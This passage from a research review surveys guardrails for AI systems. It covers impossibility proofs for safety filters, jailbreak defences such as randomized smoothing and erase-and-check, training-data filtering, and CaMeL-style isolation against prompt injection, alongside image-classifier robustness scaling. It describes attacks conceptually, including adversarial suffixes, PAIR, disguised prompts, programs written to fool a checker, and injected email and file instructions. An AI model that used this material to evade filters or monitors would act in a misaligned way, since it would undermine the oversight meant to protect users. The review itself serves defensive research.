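Pérez-Acle works out what a guardrail must refuse if it lets no attack through. In this setting, an AI system writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of allowed programs and another of forbidden ones, and every entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. A rulebook is sound if it never puts a program in the wrong group.

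For the rule "never perform a forbidden operation", a rulebook can certify every violation, because the gatekeeper can run the program and use the record of the run up to the violation as the certificate. No sound rulebook can certify every safe program. A counterexample is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would break the rule, so a sound rulebook never certifies it. The program therefore searches forever without doing anything forbidden, and the gatekeeper refuses a safe program. For two other rules, that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that it must eventually answer every request, neither kind of rulebook can be both sound and complete.

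The refused program is not much longer than the rulebook. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four sound checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker. Every sound rulebook leaves out infinitely many safe programs, so adding the refused program to the list still leaves out infinitely many others.

With a time limit the question becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole limit. But a checker that is right about every program cannot be much faster than that, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the full limit was always right, while each of the other seven was always wrong about the program written against it.

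Ordinary programs were much easier to check. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for only eight steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test passed none of them. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This offers little reassurance in security, where the attacker chooses the program, though the attacker needs the checker's code or a copy to run in order to write a program that fools it.

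Even for ordinary programs, a simple sound rule can reject many safe ones. In a complete survey of very small machines, Pérez-Acle admitted only those that contained no forbidden operation. This rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule could admit more, so these figures reflect the crudeness of this rule and not a limit that the theorem imposes.

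However, a filter does not have to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable rule that accepts every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it may reject any others. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way and rejects whatever it cannot prove safe. Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar design for language models, in which the operator approves every possible prompt and answer in advance, and say the model would then work like a large lookup table. This might suit a chatbot that books appointments, but a general assistant is useful because it answers requests that nobody anticipated.

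*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* concludes that, for a general assistant whose policy is undecidable, whoever sets the policy has to choose between blocking too much and letting too much through, and should say openly what they chose. An attack success rate therefore means little without the share of legitimate requests that the same system refuses.

### Existence, cost and rate

Examining a particular filter can also prove that it has gaps. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied formal verification, which mathematically checks a whole region of inputs at once, to three toxic-text classifiers that its researchers had trained. In every test of one type, the method found a point that should have counted as harmful but that the classifier let through. The regions lie in the classifier's internal representation of text, so such a point need not match any sentence a user could type.

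The proofs about guardrails compare as follows.

| Result | What it proves to exist | Cost of finding it | Bound on a success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev | An unprovable statement about a blocked prompt | No method given | None |
| Glukhov and colleagues, Rice's theorem | Programs that a filter cannot classify correctly | Not considered | None |
| Glukhov and colleagues, transformed or combined outputs | An attack, if the model follows instructions exactly and the filter sees one output at a time | Low if the attacker can assemble the pieces | None |
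| Ball and colleagues, prompt filters | An attack on specially built models | About the cost of writing an innocent prompt | Yes, for those models and fast filters |
| Pérez-Acle | A safe program that a sound rulebook refuses | Low for someone with the rulebook's code | None |

Ball and colleagues' bound follows from the disguise. Let r be the share of innocent prompts that the filter refuses. The filter cannot refuse noticeably more than r of the disguised prompts, because the difference could then be used to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. When the original model complies with the hidden instruction, a single attempt therefore succeeds with probability of at least about 1 − r. A filter that refuses 1% of innocent prompts stops about 1% of the attacks. Even if a filter refused half of all innocent prompts, at least one of ten independent attempts would get through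 99.9% of the time. To hold the success rate of a single attempt to 1%, the filter would have to refuse 99% of innocent prompts.

This result sets a floor on the attack success rate only for defences that rely on filters much faster than the model. The bound no longer applies if the operator gives the filter as much computing time as the model, or trains the model to refuse the instruction after decoding it.

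## Proofs and designs that bound attack success

Theorems can also put an upper bound on A(b, d), the attack success rate at attacker budget b and defence effort d, for a stated kind of attack. If the bound approaches zero as defence effort increases, attacks of that kind have no nonzero floor. The bound does not apply to attacks outside the theorem's threat model.

### A vote among altered copies

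Some automated attacks add a string of seemingly random characters to a harmful request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in the string could cut the attack's success rate to below 1% on two small open models, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2.

One defence makes N copies of every prompt and randomly changes a set share of the characters in each copy. The model answers all the copies, a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer from the larger group.

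The proof assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails once k or more of its characters change. The probability p that the attack fails on a single altered copy of the prompt then follows from counting. In the Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. This makes p about 0.99 if k = 5, about 0.78 if k = 8, and about 0.09 if k = 12.

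The vote resists with probability

Σ C(N, t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

which is the chance that at least half of the copies resist. With p = 0.8 and nine copies, this is 98%, so the attack succeeds 2% of the time.

| Copies | Attack success if p = 0.8 | if p = 0.6 | if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0% | 27% | 73% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 17% | 83% |
| 41 | 0.0008% | 9.7% | 90% |

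For any p above one half, attack success falls towards zero as the defender adds copies. Below one half, extra copies help the attacker. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a bound for any defence of this type, including those that reword the copies. The vote resists with probability at least 1 − ε if

p ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

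To hold attack success to one in 1,000, it is enough for p to be 0.69 with 100 copies, or 0.56 with 1,000.

These rates are for a single attempt. The random changes differ each time, so an attacker can retry the same prompt. Over 100 attempts at p = 0.8, the probability that at least one succeeds is 86% against nine copies and 0.08% against 41. The defender can therefore offset more attempts by using more copies, but 41 copies require 41 answers to every prompt, including the harmless ones.

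In Robey and colleagues' tests, using more than six copies of the prompt with random character swaps kept attack success below 1% on both models. An adaptive attack optimised against a stand-in for the defence did no better than the original attack. The defence made the models less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

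### Where the vote fails

The k-unstable assumption is too neat even for these strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured attack success on Llama 2 as they changed more characters, and found a smooth decline instead of a drop to zero. One of their fitted curves was

attack success = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The constant 0.013 looks like a floor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra weaken the original assumption so that an attack can still succeed on a copy with k or more changes, with probability up to ε. If ε is 5%, the probability p that a copy resists falls from 0.8 to 0.76, and the vote still drives attack success towards zero.

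That conclusion depends on how the remaining 1.3% is distributed across attack strings, which the fitted curve does not show because it averages over them. If every string works on 1.3% of its altered copies, the vote blocks almost all of the remaining attacks. If 1.3% of the strings work on nearly every altered copy, those strings still succeed after the vote, and adding more copies does not help.

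Attacks that work through meaning are harder to stop by changing a few letters, since this rarely alters what a fluent request means. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which one model rewords a request until another complies. Their defence cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested defences against 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks written in ordinary language, using six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Changing characters made the attacks more successful. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but its condition does not hold for these prompts, so it gives no bound. The study did not adapt the prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often.

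### Deleting the attack

The erase-and-check method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does not require the attack string to be fragile. It deletes the last token (a word or part of a word) of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

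If an attacker adds a string s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. The method therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request:

E[erase-and-check(P + s)] ≥ E[filter(P)], for every s of up to d tokens.

This bound holds for every budget b because it allows the attacker any amount of computation to find s. The remaining attack success comes from the filter's errors on plain harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method caught 92% of 520 such requests, so at most 8% can get past it whatever string the attacker adds. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, caught all 120 requests in its test, but a filter that misses 2.5% of requests would do the same about one time in 20.

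The residue is thus a floor for a given filter, caused by ordinary classification error. Better training can lower it, and the proof establishes no minimum.

The theorem assumes a fixed collection of requests. An attacker who can also reword the request can look for a wording that the filter misses, and erasing tokens from the end will not stop this. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, attack success stayed exactly the same no matter how many tokens the method erased.

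Defending against strings at the end of a prompt reduces usefulness only slightly. With either filter, the system still accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts. If the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere, the defense slows down quickly because the filter has to check every combination of deletions. With DistilBERT, a prompt took 0.32 seconds when the method allowed for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds when it allowed for six. Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake.

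### Leaving the knowledge out

Wolf and colleagues' proof assumes that some of the bad behaviour remains in the model. Developers can try to make this assumption false by removing dangerous text from the data before training, because a jailbreak cannot elicit a fact that the model neither knows nor can work out.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter searches for keywords and sends documents with at least two of them to a classifier that judges the content. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document the keyword search catches, about 8% to 9% of the total.

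O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models had to rate each answer separately, those trained on filtered data scored at about chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

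The threat model includes an attacker who has the model's weights and can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. The added safeguards quickly failed even when the extra training used only Wikipedia text.

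O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much, because anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The harmless stand-in data and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely stopped this. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. An attacker who already has the text gains less from the model.

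Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. The reduction in effective computation grew with model size for both methods, which suggests that the protection might grow with scale, but these experiments prove no bound.

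These results are encouraging, but both studies used small models. A frontier model may be better at working out missing facts from related ones, and neither study could test this.

Filtering training data also works better for keeping facts out of a model than for shaping its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust to attacks. Filtering would also do little against prompt injection, because an agent needs no dangerous knowledge to follow an injected instruction, such as one to send a resignation letter.

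### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

Prompt injection is easier to defend against than jailbreaks in one respect, because the attacker and the user are different people and the system knows which text came from the user. The software around the model can use this information even if the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to make this distinction, and recommends tracking where information flows through the system.

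One such design uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, such as a date or an amount, but cannot call tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this design by having the privileged model write the plan as a program. An interpreter labels each value in the program with its origin and checks the labels against a security policy before each tool call.

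Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the email. The attacker can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns, but the policy can stop this by refusing payments to account numbers from untrusted sources. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the model as a black box, so the protection does not require the model to resist the injection.

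The protection depends on the interpreter, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can leak secrets. For example, a program might set a variable to "true" and change it to "false" if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so CaMeL doesn't label it secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low.

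Garby and colleagues built a successor, LLMbda, with a computer-checked security proof. The proof establishes a form of noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of what happens on the trusted side, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The guarantee covers every program written in their language, including programs the model writes while running, even if the attacker controls every untrusted input. It assumes that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

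They compared the two systems on the banking part of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The banking part has 16 user tasks with nine attacks on each, and they ran every combination three times per model.

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 runs |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 runs |
| LLMbda's agent, checks always on | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 runs |

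With only 16 tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so the gap between LLMbda and CaMeL without policies is weak evidence of a real difference. CaMeL's policies had a clearer effect. They removed the last successful attacks, which were under 1% of runs, but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for another system, TypeGuard, which went from 15 to 8 of 21 tasks on a different part of the benchmark.

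Most of the protection came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include.

LLMbda's agent completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies because its plan can "endorse" untrusted data, marking it as trustworthy. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Both successful attacks relied on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. This attack worked in two of three runs with GPT-5.2 and in none with the other two models, so it usually succeeded in one case despite the average of 2 in 1,296.

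*Twin Agent* (2026) looks for a compromise between these extremes. One agent explores untrusted material and sends a second agent, which acts, a compressed message with only what the next step needs. A longer message gives an attacker more room to attack, but if the message is too short, the acting agent can't do its job.

Garby and colleagues report similar remaining attack success for three other systems on this benchmark, including CaMeL, and they interpret this as the limit of what tracking information can do. When a user asks an agent to follow a document's instructions, whoever writes the document controls the agent, and no label can distinguish an honest invoice from a forged one. The operator can still have the agent ask the user to confirm the payment, as TypeGuard's developers suggest.

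## Image classifiers: a plateau and its cause

Defenders of language models have only a few years of results to learn from. Researchers have tested image classifier defences against one fixed kind of attack since 2018, which gives a longer record of how attack success changes as defence effort grows and the attacker's limits stay the same.

### Eight steps per colour

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat, a horse or a truck. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. In the standard test, the attacker may change each number by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and succeeds if the classifier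 mislabels the altered image.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within the limits. Nobody can try every permitted alteration, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks, on the 10,000 test images.

Without a defence, the attacker always wins. RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, includes an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Adversarial training has raised the second figure a long way. These are the best entries on the leaderboard by year (no entry from 2022 beat the 2021 figure):

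| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

In April 2026 the 2024 entry still held first place. Its network mislabels 26.29% of attacked images, but it mislabels 6.32% even without an attack. Attacks succeed on about 21% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

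A rival entry from 2024 scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that network's unusual design lowers the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the entry second. Another entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adapted attack. A fixed set of attacks can therefore overstate a defence's robustness by several points, even in a field with standardised tests.

The defended networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best undefended classifier labels 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the 98 defended networks average 12 percentage points lower and the ten most robust average about 6 points lower. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the ten most robust trail the best undefended classifier by 21 points.

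### A curve with a floor built in

The record rose by less than 8 points between 2020 and 2024, after rising by more than 20 in the previous two years. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to work out where the rise would end. They trained eight sizes of one network design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so they used image generators to make the rest. They compared seven generator settings by FID, a score that measures how far a set of generated images differs from real ones. A perfect generator would score 0, and theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. They altered the images with a ten-step attack at every training step, so each step took about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

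They then fitted a formula for the loss L, a penalty that falls as the network does better on both unaltered and attacked images. For perfect generated images it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E stays whatever the defender spends. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A more complicated formula, in which poor images limit what extra data can achieve, gave E = 0.52.

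To turn loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their trained networks:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

An E of 0.48 then corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%, and an E of 0.52 to about 87%. With the first set of constants, the formula predicts that a network would approach its ceiling slowly.

| Parameters | Training images | Operations to train | Loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
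|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.68 | 74% |
| 316 billion | 100 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.52 | 87% |
| 316 trillion | 100 trillion | 2 × 10³² | 0.49 | 89% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.48 | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human performance on attacked images is about 90%, and that training a network to match it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

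Within the range the researchers could test, the formulas predicted the loss well on two sets of generated images not used to fit them. The formulas also implied that earlier record-setting networks were too large and trained on too few images. The researchers used this finding to beat the leading network of the same design by about one percentage point, with the same computation and less than a third of the parameters. They then set the record of 73.71% with a network of 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct.

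The ceiling is less certain than these forecasts, because the formula includes a constant and the fit has to give it some value. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a plain power law with no constant. For one good but imperfect generator, it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The two formulas with a constant put the irreducible loss for the same generator at 0.55 and 0.56, both higher than the power law's prediction.

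The floor also depends on the quality of the data. A constant of 0.56 means a ceiling of about 84%, compared with 90% for perfect images. Part of the floor that looks irreducible with one generator would disappear with a better one.

### More computation, same recipe

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked a similar question with a formula that has no ceiling. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network's size, the training method and the strength of the attack during training. They sorted the runs into 19 bands of computation, took the best from each band, and fitted

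robust accuracy (in %) = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01.

Under this formula, ten times the computation raises accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grows nearly ninefold. Their best network scored 60.14%, and reaching 73.71% from there would take hundreds of millions of times as much computation. This estimate is very rough because the exponent is rounded. The formula can't hold forever, because it eventually predicts accuracies above 100%. Computation also explained only about three quarters of the variation among the best runs.

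Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% within a year, with far less extra computation than that. The main difference was probably data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million generated images, and they noted that networks trained with the extra images improved much faster with computation than networks trained without them. Their curve describes how much networks improve with more computation when the supply of data is nearly fixed. Like a curve fitted to any single training recipe, it is a poor guide to what a defender could achieve by changing the recipe.

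Small differences in the recipe also mattered. Debenedetti and colleagues copied a published method that had scored 63.58% but got 59.92%, and couldn't find the reason despite checking their code and settings. The gap is larger than the gain they would expect from ten times the computation.

### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the predicted ceiling came from a fault in their formulas or from the test. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their record network had mislabelled under AutoAttack, marking each answer as low or high confidence. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

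On average, the human raters correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the network had mislabelled. If they would also have been right about the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling of about 90% from the first formula. GPT-4 was right about 44% of the 2,629, which gives an overall accuracy of 85.31% under the same assumption.

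Many of the altered images no longer matched their labels. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In some, the object was unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the object look convincingly like something else. For example, changes within the limit could make a horse look like a dog.

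A network that calls such a picture a dog is arguably right, but its answer counts as wrong because the label is still "horse". Much of the predicted floor therefore comes from measurement error. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test, and the human raters' error on the whole test was 9.5%. Excluding those images raises average human accuracy to 96.46% and the network's to 79.49%.

The rise in human accuracy is partly circular. The raters decided which images were valid by getting them right or wrong, so removing the invalid ones was bound to improve their score. Some of the images were also hard to classify before the attack. The raters' accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they got roughly 11% to 15% of the unaltered ones wrong. That accounts for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error. There were only three raters,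 all from the team that had predicted the ceiling, so the close match between 90.46% and the formula could be luck.

It is also unclear how well people would do if someone attacked them directly. The images in the study were designed to fool a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues say the raters' scores measure only how often the right answer was still visible. In other work they cite, alterations designed against a robust network fooled people more easily. If that result holds, the share of invalid images could grow as defences improve, and a test with fixed labels would show a plateau even if the networks kept getting better.

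Most of the network's errors today don't come from bad labels. On the valid images it is still 17 points behind the average human, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that closing this gap by scale alone is impractical. For the other errors, they propose changing the test to count an attack only if the altered image still fits its label.

Attacks that leave the object recognisable give a different picture of the human limit. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with visible changes such as coloured geometric patterns, blur or a switch to a drawn style. They set no limit on the size of the change. Six people shown one of the strongest patterns stayed above 93% accuracy even at its highest opacity. The average attack success rate across models followed

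attack success (in %) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images).

The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and the fitted line would reach zero only at about 10¹⁷·⁶ images. Making the models ten times larger helped more, cutting attack success by about 13 percentage points. The best model's rate was 10.3%. Here the errors are real failures, because people can still see the right answer, and the fitted line shows no sign of a floor. But the tests used the same changes for every model instead of searching for the worst change for each, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

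### Theorems that predicted unavoidable errors

Before these experiments, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used a fact about high-dimensional geometry in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* to prove that some errors are unavoidable for certain kinds of data.

Think of each image as a point on a sphere, with one dimension for each number in the image. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any boundary that cuts it in half. So if a class's region covers at most half of the sphere, nearly every point in it is a short step from a different label. For a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the share of a class's images that the classifier either mislabels or would mislabel after a step of length ε is at least

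1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

V measures how tightly the class's images cluster, and equals 1 if they spread evenly over the sphere. With V = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula's guarantee covers 38% of the class's images in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the number for a CIFAR-10 image, it covers all but about one image in 7 million.

The result holds for every classifier, however well trained, so it would set a floor if it applied to real photographs. Whether it does depends on V. Pictures of horses occupy a minute fraction of the possible images, nearly all of which look like static. This makes V enormous, and the result then guarantees nothing, because a classifier can leave a wide margin around a class that takes up so little of the space.

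Shafahi and colleagues proved a second version for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which they note is weak when the attacker faces a limit on each pixel. At the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, its main formula gives a guaranteed share below zero even for a class spread evenly over all possible images, so it sets no floor for the benchmark. A sharper form can give a positive guarantee if the classifier assigns the class only a small share of the space, which they call realistic for a dataset with 1,000 categories. That guarantee also weakens as the class's images cluster more tightly. They also built an example in which adding dimensions does not make a class fundamentally less robust. They conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the data distribution, not the number of dimensions.

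Related proofs start from a classifier's ordinary mistakes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that these proofs assume only that the classifier is wrong in some region. Gilmer and colleagues studied such a case in 2018, using artificial data on two spheres, one inside the other. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one point in 1,000 of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions. Half of all points then lie within about 0.056 of a mistake. If it is wrong on only one in a million, that distance is at most about 0.086. Reducing ordinary errors a thousandfold therefore increases the distance by only about 50%. This does not imply a floor, since a classifier with no errors has no vulnerable points.

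Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict. In their example, the data contain one fairly reliable clue that an attacker cannot change and many weak clues that a small alteration can reverse. A classifier that combines the weak clues does better on unaltered data but fails under attack. The losses in ordinary accuracy that Bunzel measured fit this account. Defenders have still improved both since 2018, with robust accuracy on the leaderboard rising by 30 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 6.5.

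Another explanation for the errors is a shortage of data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises work by Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that learning to be robust can require far more examples than ordinary learning. The gains from training on hundreds of millions of generated images support this explanation. If a shortage of data were the cause, the error rate would fall slowly as data increased, with no floor, although the cost of more data could make this slow decline hard to distinguish from a floor.

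### From pixels to prompts

Nobody has found a limit for attacks on language models like the 8/255 limit on changes to an image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position*. The correct label for a photograph depends on what it shows, so replacing a cat with a dog is not a successful attack, and the test needs a rule that keeps the image roughly the same. A language model that should never give out a weapon recipe should withhold it whatever the prompt, so an attacker may use any text and the defender must guard against all of it. If robust accuracy on images stalls between 70% and 80% against changes of 8/255, there is reason to expect slower progress against open-ended prompts.

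Successful attacks are harder to find on language models than on image classifiers, which helps the defender. An image attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel, and Rando and colleagues report that such automated attacks reliably find close to the worst case. The same calculation is much less useful for text, which is made of separate words, and in early 2025 skilled people still found better jailbreaks than programs did. An attacker who can reach a language model only through a company's website also cannot inspect its weights. A prompt that breaks a language model may therefore stay undiscovered for longer than an image that fools a classifier, so a low measured success rate is weaker evidence of a low true rate for language models than for image classifiers.

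The CIFAR-10 test also forces a classifier to choose one of ten labels even when an image has become unrecognisable. A language model can refuse, ask what the user means, or hand the request to a person, though this makes it somewhat less useful to honest users. An operator can also block an account after repeated attempts, which has no equivalent in the image test. A plateau on the image test therefore doesn't imply a plateau of the same height for a deployed language model.

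The finding about invalid images carries over most directly, since an attacker who rewords a harmful request may end up with a harmless one, and a judge may still count the answer as a success. These errors are harder to correct for in language models. Every CIFAR-10 image has a label fixed in advance, and three people could check the doubtful cases within days, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

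Some language models also accept images, so researchers can test them directly against the pixel attack. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, extra computation did little to improve the robustness of one such model, which had only light adversarial training, until the researchers reduced the limit on pixel changes to 16/255. At that limit, extra computation helped even models with no adversarial training. The benefit of extra computation thus depends on how far the attacker can move from the training data, and an attacker writing a prompt can move as far as they like.

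## Scaling experiments on language models

If attacks on language models have a rate floor, their success rate should level off above zero as defence effort increases and the attacker's budget stays fixed. Several groups have come close to testing this by training models against attacks, using larger models, or giving models more time to reason. Whether the success rate kept falling depended largely on how strong the attacker was and what they could change.

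### Training against attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers that choose between two answers, which leaves little doubt about whether an attack worked. Their six classification tasks included spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and checking whether two passwords match. They used two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful questions.

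Each attack added a short string of tokens to an example that the model had classified correctly, and it succeeded if the model's answer changed. The researchers searched for these strings by trying random tokens, by using GCG, which relies on the model's gradients, and by using BEAST, which does not.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, even though the test attack ran for at least twice as many steps as the training attacks. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved, whereas image classifiers lose accuracy when trained to be robust.

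Training against GCG also protected the models against BEAST, a weaker attack not used in training, and the protection did not plateau in the range studied. This is good evidence against a floor of 5% or more for attacks of this type, but it gives little evidence about a much smaller floor because the tests used only 500 examples.

The models had trained only on attack strings at the end of the prompt, and the training protected them less when the attacker put the string elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or levelled off. When it came at the start, no model of any size gained reliable protection, though Howe and colleagues ran this resource-intensive test only once per model.

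This flat result may not be a floor, because the defender had not trained on strings at the start of the prompt. Doing so would probably help, as it did for strings at the end. The harder problem is that an attacker can then change something else, so repeated training helps the defender only if each round also protects against some attacks that nobody has tried yet. The results for strings near the end suggest that larger models get more of this protection, but no model got enough to protect it against strings at the start.

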